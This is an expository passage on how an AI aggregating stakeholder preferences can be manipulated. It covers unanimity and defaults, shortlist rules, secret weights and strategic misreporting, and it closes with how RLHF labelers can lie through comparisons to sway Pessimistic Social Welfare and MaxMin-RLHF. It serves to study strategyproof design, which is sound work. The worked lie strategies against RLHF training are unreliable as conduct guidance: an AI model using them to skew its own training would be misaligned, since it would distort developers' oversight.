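A change may also fail because nobody proposes a version that everyone would accept. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), language models represented three groups with different interests. One representative chose a plan, and all three then voted on it. In 12 games, the menu contained exactly one compromise that would benefit everyone. The models played each game under two conditions, giving 24 final offers per voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, each at some group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, both for the compromise. In the other 22 unanimity cases, the compromise never reached a final vote.

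A second experiment used 60 new games with four plans each, two of which would benefit everyone. The representative whose group stood to lose asked for one of these two every time, but the proposer offered one in only six games. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about as many as random choice would produce. Voters accepted every offer that helped all three groups, and the representative facing a loss rejected every harmful one. The failures therefore came from poor proposals rather than hold-outs, though voters who face a single final offer have no reason to hold out. An AI that evaluates all the options itself would not overlook a plan that benefits everyone, if someone has put that plan on its list.

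Combining decisions can create new compromises. Suppose one change would raise Ann's welfare by 0.4 and lower Ben's by 0.2, while another would do the reverse. The AI rejects each change on its own, because 0.4 is less than 2.33 times 0.2. Together they raise each person's welfare by 0.2, so the package passes at every possible weight.

Charroin and Vanberg (2024) calculate in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules* that if people vote honestly on one proposal at a time, and gains and losses are equally likely and equally large, majority rule yields twice the average benefit of unanimity with three voters, six times with five and 70 times with nine. But in simulations where voters could trade votes, unanimity did better than majority rule once three voters had at least nine proposals to trade over, or five voters had at least 12. Majority rule allows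 trades that harm the other voters, whereas under unanimity a trade has to benefit everyone.

Charroin and Vanberg then tested vote trading on 144 people in groups of three. Under unanimity, groups struck 67% of the predicted deals that combined two projects, but only 23% of those that combined three. An AI could search for such packages much more thoroughly than people do, but stakeholders would still have a reason to exaggerate their losses on each part to get more in the rest of the package.

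### Control of the default

Because the default has such an advantage, influencing which option is the default can be worth more than any lie about utilities. Nothing Ann reports will get her X if Y is the default, but if she can make X the default, she can keep it with an exaggeration of 0.015. She could do this by starting on X before the AI considers the question, or by persuading whoever sets up the AI that X is the normal state of affairs. Neither would help her against a fixed-weight agent, for which the default matters only in a tie.

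A recent change in EU sanctions shows how much the default matters. Gros (2025) explains in *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* that the freeze on Russian assets used to lapse unless all member states renewed it every six months, so a single government could end it by refusing. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, so it now continues if nobody acts. The assets and the governments' preferences had not changed, but withholding consent no longer released the money.

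The voting rule can itself become a default. Heinz and Batista Cabanas quote Thu Nguyen, of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, who notes that the EU can end the unanimity rule only by unanimous agreement. An AI would have the same problem if its stakeholders could change its default or its set of weights only with everyone's consent.

A very bad default creates a different problem, because almost any proposal improves on it. If the default were worth 0 to both Ann and Ben, X would pass at every weight, although Ben would much prefer Y. He could still block X by lying, but he would risk ending up with nothing. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) found a similar weakness in tests with parties that shared an AI decision rule. One party gave a false value for its own exception, and the resulting change passed every company's veto because it was still better than no change.

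In the same tests, unanimity also let a mistaken party block a correct fix. These conflicts were resolved when a veto could stand only if an independent tester had re-measured the disputed cases. But the tests used the true values as the re-measurement, so this remedy was bound to work. It can't be applied to how much Ann dislikes Y, because nobody can re-measure that.

### Safety and the cost of doing nothing

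A bias towards the default makes sense when a wrong action can do far more harm than a delay. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) gives conditions under which unanimity produces the highest expected welfare of all rules that treat voters alike and ignore how strongly they feel. In the proof, a few voters may suffer enormous losses and many have little at stake.

Suppose ten people vote on a change. Two of them will each either gain 12 or lose 144, and the other eight will each either gain or lose 1, with even chances in each case. If exactly one person objects, the chance is one in five that the objector would lose 144, in which case the change would lower the total by 124. Otherwise it would raise the total by 30. The average effect is a loss of 0.8, so the group should let one objector stop the change.

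An AI that received honest utilities wouldn't need this precaution, because it would see the loss of 144 in the reports. The argument applies when the AI can't trust what people say about the strength of their preferences, or when its scale can't represent extreme losses.

Buchanan and Tullock argue for near-unanimity when a decision could take away people's property or basic rights, but favour less demanding rules for most other public decisions. An AI could follow this advice by using a wide set of weights for decisions that might do grave harm and a narrow one for routine matters. Waiting can also have benefits. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a finding by Eraslan and Merlo that a majority may divide a surplus too early, when the group as a whole would gain by letting it grow.

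But inaction can harm people just as much as action. In another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock count the failure to take a useful joint action as a cost. If X is the default and Ann blocks Y, Ben is 0.5 worse off than he would have been under Y, the same amount he would lose if the AI moved from Y to X. Yet with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the AI counts a loss from acting 2.33 times as heavily as an equal gain that someone misses because it didn't act. That may be right for a treatment that could kill the patient, but it is much harder to defend if X is the default only because it came first.

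Critics of the EU's veto make the same point about real victims. After Orbán lost power in April 2026, Benton (2026) asked in *Is the EU ready to drop unanimous voting?* whether the problem had been Orbán or the rule. Human Rights Watch blames the rule in *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026). Under Orbán, Hungary prevented or delayed support for Ukraine and blocked sanctions against war criminals, and Human Rights Watch expects other governments to obstruct such measures in future.

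Unanimity can even fail to prevent wrongful action. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) cites Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result that requiring unanimous juries can raise the chance of convicting an innocent person. A juror with doubts knows their vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. They may take the others' agreement as evidence of guilt and vote to convict as well, even though the others have reasoned the same way.

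*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) proposes letting voters consent, dissent or veto. A change passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes it, so voters can express doubt without blocking the change. In one example, three people want the same thing, and each has evidence that is right two times out of three. Unanimity leads them to the decision their combined evidence supports in about 88% of cases, and the proposed rule always does. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), by the same economists, found that the proposed rule also worked better than unanimity with real participants.

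An AI could copy this by letting stakeholders report doubts about a proposal separately from the harm it would do them. This would help when people share a goal but disagree about the facts. It wouldn't stop Ann, who knows exactly what X and Y are worth to her. In Bouton and colleagues' model, anyone who prefers the status quo for private reasons always uses the veto.

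## Unanimity without a default: several permitted options and how one is picked

Without a default option, an AI that follows the unanimity rule has nothing to fall back on when the admissible weights rank the options differently. It can still drop every option that some other option beats at every admissible weight. If several options remain, the AI needs another way to pick one. Stakeholders may then lie to change which options remain or to influence the final pick.

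### What goes on the shortlist

With honest reports, Y beats X at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so the shortlist contains only Y.

An AI could instead keep only the options that have the highest total at some admissible weight. With two options this gives the same shortlist, but with three it can give a shorter one. In the earlier example, three options P, Q and M are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to Ann and Ben. M is unbeaten because neither P nor Q beats it at every weight, but no admissible weight gives M the highest total.

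Whether the AI should drop M depends on whether it may choose at random. A coin toss between P and Q is worth 0.5 to each person on average, which beats M at every weight. When the admissible set has no gaps, an option is never best if and only if some lottery over the other options beats it at every weight. This follows from the minimax theorem. An AI that must choose without randomizing has good reason to keep M, which the maximin rule also picks. "Shortlist" below means the longer list, which contains all the unbeaten options.

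### When one shortlist is better than another

To say whether Ann gains from a lie, we need to know which shortlists she prefers. Her utilities for single options aren't enough to determine this, because she may not know how the AI will choose from a shortlist.

In 1977 the economist Jerry Kelly proposed a cautious criterion for comparing shortlists. Under it, Ann prefers one shortlist to another if every option on the first is at least as good for her as every option on the second, and at least one is better than one on the second. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) points out that this assumes very little about her. But *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) notes that it leaves many pairs of shortlists unranked.

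Brandt and Brill, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, compare Kelly's criterion with two others, which go back to Peter Fishburn and Peter Gärdenfors. For someone who prefers a to b and b to c, the criteria give these answers:

| Is the first shortlist better? | Kelly | Fishburn | Gärdenfors |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} or {b, c} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
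| {a, b} or {b} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {a, b} or {a, b, c} | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| {a, b} or {a, c} | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| {a, c} or {b} | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Kelly's criterion suits someone who knows nothing about how the AI makes the final pick. Such a person can't be sure that removing c helps, because the AI might pick b from {a, b} but a from {a, b, c}. Fishburn's criterion excludes that possibility. According to *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021), one justification for it is a chairperson who always picks the first available option in a fixed order that the voters don't know. Removing c can't make such a chairperson switch from a to b. Gärdenfors's criterion ignores the options that both shortlists share. None of the three criteria can rank {a, c} against {b}, since that depends on how much risk the person will accept.

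A rule is strategyproof in Kelly's sense if no lie gives the liar a shortlist they prefer by Kelly's criterion. This test is easy to pass because the criterion ranks few pairs of shortlists. If a rule fails it, people can gain by lying even when they know nothing about the final pick.

### Only the full set of weights passes Kelly's test

Suppose the AI allows every weight vector that gives each person at least some weight. One option then beats another only if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, which is the Pareto rule. Allan Feldman proved in 1979 that this rule is strategyproof in Kelly's sense, and Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, note that this holds even if people like some options equally.

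To see why, suppose Ann could get a better shortlist by lying. The honest shortlist includes one of her favourites, so the new one must contain only favourites, and the lie must have removed an option she likes less. With her false report, some option on the new shortlist beats the removed one. Nobody else changed their report, so none of the others prefers the removed option. Ann doesn't prefer it either, because the option that beats it is one of her favourites. The removed option was therefore already beaten when she was honest, so it can't have been on the honest shortlist for the lie to remove.

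If nobody is indifferent between options, the Pareto rule also passes the test with Fishburn's criterion. Very few other well-known rules do, according to *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*. But the Pareto rule fails with Gärdenfors's criterion, as Brandt and Brill show with four people. The first ranks the options c, d, b, a, the second ranks them c, d, a, b, and the other two rank them a, b, c, d. Everyone prefers c to d, so the shortlist is a, b and c. If the first person falsely reports d, c, a, b, then d returns to the shortlist and b drops off, because everyone now seems to prefer a to b. The first person has exchanged b for d, which they like better, and this is a definite gain if the AI picks from the shortlist with equal chances.

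With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the AI fails even Kelly's test. If Ann reports X at 0.62 instead of 0.6, X beats Y by 0.494 to 0.49 at a weight of 0.7 for her, while Y still wins at lower weights. Both options are then on the shortlist, and by Kelly's criterion Ann prefers this to a shortlist with only Y. She can't remove Y, because she would have to claim that she prefers X by more than 1.17.

Ben can remove X again by reporting Y at 0.72 instead of 0.7. But if Ann claims to prefer X by more than three sevenths, or about 0.43, nothing Ben can report will remove it. Each of them can therefore guarantee their favourite a place on the shortlist. If both do so, the shortlist is the same as under the Pareto rule.

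A wider range solves the problem only if it includes weights arbitrarily close to 1 for each person. Suppose Ann's reports count, but her weight has an upper limit below 1. If everyone else slightly prefers Y and Ann prefers X much more weakly than that, only Y is shortlisted. Ann could get X shortlisted too by claiming the strongest possible preference for it. So among sets that give everyone some influence, only the full set passes Kelly's test.

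With the random utilities used earlier, and weights from 0.3 to 0.7, someone can change the shortlist in their own favour by lying in about 45% of cases, if the other person is honest. In 26% of cases, Ann and Ben disagree but the honest shortlist has only one option, and the person whose favourite is missing can add it. In another 19%, both options are on the honest shortlist, and at least one person can remove the other's favourite. With a default, lying can help someone in only 34% of cases, because some changes to the shortlist no longer matter. For example, if Y is the default, adding X to the shortlist doesn't help Ann.

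### Strategyproof rules tend to give long shortlists

The Pareto rule keeps anything that a single person likes best, however much the others dislike it. Brandt and colleagues investigate whether a more selective rule could pass Kelly's test. They consider rules based on people's rankings, which may contain ties. Ties are common. For example, a voter who cares about the environment may find every party that denies climate change equally unacceptable. People who report utilities to an AI will also often give two options the same number.

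Their three main theorems are these:

| Rules covered | Size of the problem | What happens if the rule passes Kelly's test |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that use only the positions people give each option | At least four options and three people, or five options and two people | Some shortlist includes an option that the Pareto rule would drop |
| Rules that use only the number of people who prefer each option to each other option, and never keep an option that the Pareto rule would drop | At least three options | Every shortlist includes a favourite of each person |
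| Rules under which any option can be the only one on the shortlist | At least three options and four people | Some shortlist includes an option that would lose a majority vote against every other option |

A rule based on positions cannot pass Kelly's test if it never keeps an option that the Pareto rule would drop. In an example with three people, the first likes a and b equally and puts c and d equal last. The second has the opposite preferences, and the third puts a first and the rest equal last. The Pareto rule drops b, because the first two people are indifferent between a and b and the third prefers a. If b and c trade places in everyone's ranking, the Pareto rule drops c instead, and if b and d trade places, it drops d. But each option receives the same collection of positions in all three cases, so a rule based on positions has to return the same shortlist each time. If it never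 keeps an option that the Pareto rule would drop, that shortlist can contain only a. In the first case, the second person then gets neither of their favourites, but Brandt and colleagues prove that such a rule can pass Kelly's test only if every shortlist includes a favourite of each person.

The proof of the theorem for rules based on pairwise counts is by contradiction. If one person could end up without a favourite on the shortlist, everyone else could always restrict the shortlist to their own favourites by submitting the same ranking. Brandt and colleagues show that smaller and smaller groups would then have the same power, until two halves of the population could each force a different winner, which is impossible.

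The proof of the last theorem starts from the fact that, under a strategyproof rule of this type, a group that can always keep its least favourite option off the shortlist can also restrict the shortlist to its favourites. If the shortlist never included an option that loses every majority vote, every majority would have this power. Brandt and colleagues then construct a series of cases in which the rule would have to choose only option a and also only option b.

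None of these theorems holds if people can't report ties. Several selective rules then pass Kelly's test, including some that depend only on majority votes. Even when people can report ties, a rule outside the first two classes can be somewhat more selective. Brandt and colleagues describe one that treats everyone alike, passes Kelly's test and never keeps an option that the Pareto rule would drop, but can overrule a single dissenter. They leave open how large a minority such a rule could overrule.

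The first two theorems don't cover an AI that adds up weighted utilities, because it also uses the strength of preferences. The last theorem extends to such an AI because, if each ranking always comes with the same utilities, a rule for utilities becomes a rule for rankings, and any lie that helps someone under the new rule also helps them under the old one. But the theorem only shows that the AI must sometimes shortlist an option that loses every majority vote, which may be right if a minority needs the option badly and the majority hardly cares.

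### A final pick that everyone can predict

The AI could put all the options in a fixed order in advance and pick the first one that makes the shortlist. The first option in the order then works as a default, and the later ones are further defaults if it doesn't make the shortlist. Ann gets X by overstating it by 0.015 if X comes before Y, but this lie gains her nothing if Y comes first. With three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again, because the procedure returns a single option without using chance.

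The AI could also pick from the shortlist by equal weights or by maximin, but then drawing up the shortlist first has no effect. The shortlist always includes a maximin choice and, provided equal weights are admissible, the option with the highest total at those weights. The AI therefore rewards exactly the same lies as an ordinary fixed-weight or maximin agent. If Ann reports X at 0.62, the AI still picks Y under either method.

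A lottery gives each option on the shortlist a real chance of being picked. If the AI tosses a coin between X and Y, Ann gains 0.1 on average from a lie of just 0.015, while Ben loses 0.25.

Lotteries that depend on rankings in other ways can be harder to manipulate. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count a lie as successful only if it raises the liar's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their ranking. If people report no ties, no lie succeeds under many lotteries. One such lottery gives each option a chance in proportion to the number of people who rank it first. Another uses the square or a higher power of that number, which favours the leader more. If six people rank Y first and four rank X first, Y's chance is 60% with the plain numbers, 69% with squares and 88% with fifth powers.

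Lotteries that give every shortlisted option an equal chance do less well. If they pass the test, they can't both avoid every option the Pareto rule would drop and always choose the option that beats all others in majority votes when there is one. If people may report ties, an equal-chance lottery that passes the test and uses only options the Pareto rule would keep must always draw from the favourites of the same one or two people.

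This test is too lenient here, because Ann knows her own utilities. Suppose someone prefers a to b and b to c, and a lie would replace an equal chance of each with b for certain. The test doesn't count this as a successful lie, since some people with that ranking would prefer the lottery. But someone who likes b almost as much as a would gain by lying.

Lederer takes utilities into account and asks who would have a reason to lie. One of the rules in the 2025 paper adopts an option if all but $k$ people rank it first. Otherwise, it draws one person at random and adopts that person's favourite. Someone never gains by lying under this rule if

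$$u(1)-u(2)\ \ge\ k\,\big(u(2)-u(m)\big),$$

where $u(1)$, $u(2)$ and $u(m)$ are their utilities for their best, second-best and worst options.

Suppose $k$ is 1 and there are ten people. Eight rank Y first, Ann ranks X first, and the tenth person ranks Z first. If everyone is honest, Y has an 80% chance of being picked, and X and Z have 10% each. If Ann claims that Y is her favourite, nine people agree and Y wins for certain. Suppose X is worth 0.6 to her and Y is worth 0.4. If Z is worth 0, lying raises her expected utility from 0.38 to 0.40. If Z is worth 0.3, lying lowers it from 0.41 to 0.40. She gains by lying only if Z is worth less than 0.2 to her.

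Lederer proves that rules based on positions can't do much better than this. Decisiveness is even harder to achieve if people may be almost indifferent between their two best options. A lottery that gives nobody a reason to lie, and never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other option, then can't guarantee an option a chance much higher than the share of people who rank it first. If 60% rank it first, its guaranteed chance is little more than 60%. With four or more options, no lottery can always pick an option that beats every other in majority votes without giving somebody a reason to lie, even if an option's utility to a person depends only on where they rank it, in the same known way for everyone.

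### A final pick that nobody can predict

The AI might hand the shortlist to a person or committee whose choice the stakeholders can't foresee. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, give the example of the 1824 US presidential election, which the House of Representatives settled after no winner had emerged. The House's choice surprised some voters more than others. Earlier theorems about manipulation with ties had assumed that everyone agreed on the chances of each outcome.

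Duggan and Schwartz drop that assumption. They consider people who rank at least three options without ties, and rules with three properties. First, every option makes the shortlist for some combination of reports. Second, nobody can always make their favourite the only option on it. Third, the shortlist has only one option when everyone submits the same ranking, or when one person differs from the rest only by swapping the top two. Under any such rule, an optimist, who judges a shortlist by its best option, or a pessimist, who judges it by its worst, can sometimes gain by lying. Duggan and Schwartz also show that, whatever the liar believes about the chances of each option on the shortlists produced by the honest report and the lie, some utilities that fit their ranking make the lie worthwhile in expectation.

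The theorem doesn't apply to the Pareto rule, because one dissenter is enough to keep two options on the shortlist. It may apply to an AI with a narrower set. Suppose the AI serves 100 people whose utilities for three options are always 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order. Both ways described earlier of extending Ann and Ben's range to 100 people keep everyone's weight below one half, so a single dissenter can't keep a second option on the shortlist. The theorem then applies, and an optimist or a pessimist will sometimes have a reason to lie.

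If Ann is an optimist, she gains by adding X to a shortlist that contained only Y. If she is a pessimist, she neither gains nor loses, because the worst option is still Y.

Demeze-Jouatsa (2021), in *Ambiguous Social Choice Functions*, studies a more refined pessimist, who compares two lists of possible outcomes by their worst outcomes, then by their second worst if those are equal, and so on. If one list runs out before they find a difference, they prefer the longer list. The organiser announces a menu of voting rules, collects the votes, and then picks a rule by a process whose chances nobody knows, such as a horse race. Demeze-Jouatsa compares the voters to journal reviewers who don't know whether the editor combining their recommendations is a pessimist or an optimist.

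The paper assumes that nobody ranks two options equally and that an option wins for certain if everyone ranks it first. It proves that nobody can gain by lying exactly when the possible winners are always the favourites of some fixed group of people. If the procedure must also treat everyone alike, that group has to include everyone, so an option that is everybody's second choice can never win.

Options P, Q and M from earlier show how a compromise, here M, can give someone a reason to misreport. When everyone reports honestly, all three are on the shortlist, both under the Pareto rule and with weights from 0.3 to 0.7. If Ann reports that M is worth 0 to her instead of 0.4, M drops off under both. Her worst outcome is still Q, but her second worst is now P instead of M, so she prefers the new shortlist even though she is extremely cautious.

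Demeze-Jouatsa's criterion does not depend on how good the compromise is. If M were worth 0.8 to both Ann and Ben, the Pareto rule would still keep all three options, and removing M would still be better by the criterion. But if the AI picked among the permitted options with equal chances, removing M would lower Ann's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.5. Real people would probably not hide a compromise that good, so the theorem may exclude more rules than necessary.

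### Whether an unknown weight deters cautious liars

An AI could also keep its final weight vector secret. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) studies voters who know how everyone else has voted but not which of several methods will decide the election. It distinguishes voters who lie only if the lie is sure to help under every method from voters who lie if it might help and can't hurt.

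Uncertainty can deter the more cautious group. With three candidates and four voters, someone can gain by lying in 25% of possible elections under the Borda count, and in 15% under a version of Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. But no lie is sure to help under both. Holliday and Pacuit prove that this remains true for any larger number of voters. With four candidates, however, some lies are sure to help under both.

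Uncertainty about the method is less effective against people who lie whenever it can't hurt them. It may even encourage them, because a lie that makes no difference under one method may help under another. With three candidates and seven voters, uncertainty between the Borda count and instant-runoff voting created more opportunities for such lies than either method did alone. Holliday and Pacuit could eliminate these lies only by adding unreasonable methods, such as letting one voter's ranking of two candidates settle the election between them. Such methods make it risky for voters to reverse two candidates in their rankings, but they wouldn't deter Ann from exaggerating how much she prefers X, since her ranking stays the same.

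Suppose the AI draws Ann's weight at random from between 0.3 and 0.7 after the reports come in, then picks the option with the higher total. If Ann is honest, she gets Y at every weight. If she reports 1 for X and 0 for Y, she gets X whenever her weight is above one third, which has about a 92% chance of happening. No lie can get her X at a weight of 0.3, so she would stay honest if she lied only when certain to gain. But this lie can't leave her worse off, so she would tell it if she only wanted to avoid a loss.

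With a third option, some lies become risky. Suppose Z is worth 0 to Ann and 0.8 to Ben, and Ann considers understating Y:

| Ann's report for Y | Choice if her weight is 0.3 | Choice if her weight is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (honest) | Y | Y |
| 0.3 | Y | X |
| 0.2 | Z | X |

If Ann reports Y at 0.2, she may get her favourite option or her least favourite, depending on the weight. Reporting it at 0.3 is safe, but she can only know that if she has a good idea of Ben's reports. Keeping the weight secret therefore works best when people also know little about one another.

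Even then, Ann can safely overstate X. At any given weight, a higher report for X can only move the choice to X, which she likes best. To prevent this lie too, the AI could count everyone's favourite as 1 and their least favourite as 0, as described earlier for fixed weights. Ann could then no longer raise X, and if she didn't know Ben's reports, understating Y would always risk getting Z.

The AI would also have to fix its secret weights before it saw any reports, as Holliday and Pacuit recommend for the chair of a committee. Otherwise, whoever controls the weights could read the reports and then choose weights that give the result they want. If the AI used the same weights each time, people who use it repeatedly could work them out from its choices and then lie as they would to a fixed-weight agent.

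## Evidence from training AI on feedback from people who may lie

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers infer people's utilities from their choices between pairs of answers instead of asking for them directly. These people, called labelers, can therefore mislead the developer only by lying about which answer they prefer.

### How labelers can lie through comparisons

Most training methods assume that labelers are a little erratic, and that the more they prefer an answer, the more often they pick it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual version of this assumption, someone with utilities $u(X)$ and $u(Y)$ picks X with probability

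$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(X)-u(Y))}}.$$

Suppose X and Y are two styles of answer. Ann prefers X by 0.2, so she picks it about 55% of the time. Ben prefers Y by 0.5, so he picks it about 62% of the time. Ann can appear to prefer X by 0.5 just by picking it 62% of the time. If she always picks X, her preference for it appears unlimited.

Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so Ann can't make a general complaint by lowering X and Y equally. But a method that protects the worst-off labeler needs information about how well off each one is. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, get it from a common assumption. Every answer has known features, which might include its length or politeness, and its utility to a labeler is the sum of those features, each multiplied by a private coefficient. An answer with none of the features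 is therefore worth zero to everyone. A liar chooses false coefficients and makes every comparison as someone with those coefficients would.

### Two methods that reward different lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two training methods from 2024, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, reward lying. With enough data, Pessimistic Social Welfare picks the answer with the highest total utility, as a fixed-weight agent with equal weights would. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the lowest utility, which is the maximin rule with the full set of weights.

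Each method has one counterexample, with two possible answers, a and b, and two labelers, one of whom lies. In both examples, the liar values a at 0.5 and b at 0.75. The other labeler also values a at 0.5, but values b at 0 in the first example and 0.375 in the second. The liar pretends to dislike a feature that only a has, which lowers their reported value for a to 0 and leaves b at 0.75.

| Method | Honest scores | Scores after the lie |
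|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Social Welfare | a: 1.00, b: 0.75 | a: 0.50, b: 0.75 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | a: 0.50, b: 0.375 | a: 0, b: 0.375 |

Both methods switch from a to b, and the liar gains 0.25. The proof covers only models that always give the same answer. If the model could vary its answers, MaxMin-RLHF would train it to give b four times in seven after the lie, and the liar would still gain about 0.14.

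Both of these lies understate a's value, but Pessimistic Social Welfare also rewards overstating, because a sum depends on the scale of each person's utilities (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia 2024, *Policy Aggregation*). In the first example, the liar can get b by multiplying all their coefficients by more than two. This fails against MaxMin-RLHF, because b's score depends on the other labeler's 0.375. With that method, the liar can get b by shrinking all their coefficients by more than a quarter, so that a seems to be worth less than 0.375 to them.

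The two methods therefore reward opposite kinds of lying. An honest labeler with the liar's utilities picks b over a about 56% of the time. The liar can get b from Pessimistic Social Welfare by exaggerating all their preferences, which means picking b more than 62% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF chooses b if they instead understate all their preferences, picking b less than 55% of the time and weakening their other choices to the same degree.

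A developer would struggle to detect someone who lies inconsistently, because honest people are inconsistent too. In the kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, people who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent labelers from real training data, and the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute the inconsistency to people having no opinion or making one up on the spot, not to strategy. But a method that treats inconsistency as a sign of weak preference can't distinguish these causes from strategic lying.

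### How much harm one liar can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can destroy almost all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise achieve. Suppose ten labelers each value answer a at 0.1 and answer b at 0, while an eleventh values a at 0 and b at 0.01. With honest reports, a wins with a total value of about 1, against 0.01 for b. But b also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to love this feature, b seems to be worth almost exactly 1 to them, and with suitable numbers b narrowly wins. The liar then gains 0.01 while the other ten labelers lose 0.1 each.

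This lie overstates b, and it works because the honest labelers use only a tenth of the strength that the method allows them to express. If they exaggerated as much as the liar, a would win by about 10 to 1. The harm stays within the limit for any fixed-weight agent, which is the liar's weight times the exaggeration. Each labeler has a weight of 1/11 and the exaggeration is about 0.99, so the limit is about 0.09, and average welfare falls by about that much.

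The paper has no corresponding result for MaxMin-RLHF, but it is easy to construct an example in which one labeler's lie changes the outcome. Suppose 100 labelers value a at 1 and b at 0.01, while one more values a at 0.99 and b at 1. If this last labeler claims that a is worth 0, MaxMin-RLHF switches from a to b, and the lowest true utility falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, one liar could not outweigh 100 people with such strong preferences unless the method accepted reports about 100 times as strong as theirs.

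### What a truthful method has to give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. More data doesn't help, because this limit holds even if the developer knows everyone's reported preferences perfectly.

The proof gives each answer its own feature, so that labelers can rank the answers in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must then either always pick one labeler's favourite or choose between only two answers. Suppose it always picks Ann's favourite, and she values one answer at 1 and another at just under 1. Everyone else values Ann's favourite at almost nothing and the other answer at 1. The method picks Ann's favourite, which has a total value of about 1, although the other answer has a total of almost $k$. If the method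 chooses between only two answers, both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

Choosing at random doesn't improve the guarantee, since a random dictatorship can miss a good compromise. But a random dictatorship does reach the limit of $1/k$ of the best total whenever nobody values an answer below zero, because each labeler has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite. Typical cases can be much better than the worst one. For Ann and Ben, the limit is 50%, but tossing a coin between X and Y achieves 86% of the best total.

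### Taking the median of uncertain estimates

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add the assumption that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations of features form a box, or hyperrectangle. For example, a model that can be brief or long, and polite or blunt, must be able to combine these in all four ways. The counterexamples violate this assumption because the model can choose only between two fixed combinations of features.

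With a box, the model can settle each feature separately by asking whether more of it is good or bad. The proposed algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. For each labeler, find the coefficients that make their answers most likely.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set of all the coefficients that fit the labeler's answers reasonably well.
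3. Pick one list of coefficients from each labeler's set and take the median for every feature separately. Do this for all possible picks and collect the resulting lists in a set $M$.
4. Score each policy, meaning each way the model could behave, by its lowest value under any list in $M$.
5. Train the model to follow the policy with the highest score.

If $\phi(\pi)$ stands for the average features of the model's answers under policy $\pi$, the algorithm solves

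$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in M}\ \theta\cdot\phi(\pi).$$

Suppose the only feature is whether an answer is in style X or style Y, and the labelers are Ann, Ben and Cat, who has the same utilities as Ann. Ann and Cat prefer X by 0.2 each, and Ben prefers Y by 0.5. With perfect estimates, the median is a preference for X by 0.2, so the model always gives X. Ben can't change that by exaggerating his preference for Y, because the median stays the same. But the median also doesn't reflect how strong his preference really is, so the model gives X even though total utility is 1.4 for X and 1.5 for Y.

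When the number of labelers is even, the method can't use the ordinary median. The ordinary median of two numbers is their average, so with only Ann and Ben it would reward exaggeration, as the sum does. The proof assumes that the median is one labeler's own value. Always taking the lower or always taking the higher of the two middle values would ensure this, but with only Ann and Ben it would make one option the default unless both agreed to change it.

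### The two guarantees

The first guarantee limits what a liar can gain. If there are $d$ features and each labeler makes $n$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ labeler $i$ gains at most

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is large if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some policy that the model might adopt. The comparisons have to cover all policies, not only the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them. Labelers can't influence $\kappa_i$, since it depends on the questions and not on their answers. With four times as many comparisons, the limit on the gain falls by about half.

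The second guarantee limits how far average welfare falls short of the best possible level, if labelers are honest:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more labelers take part. The second comes from imperfect estimates, and it grows with the number of labelers. If the number of labelers doubles, each one has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend both guarantees to tasks in which the model takes several steps in a row.

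The first term also depends on the proof's assumption that the median of a large group lies close to its average. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer X by 0.1 and 30% prefer Y by 0.5. Y is better on average by 0.08, but the median favours X however many labelers there are. The claimed convergence to the best policy therefore fails when a minority cares much more than the majority.

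### Whether the median or the pessimism deters lying

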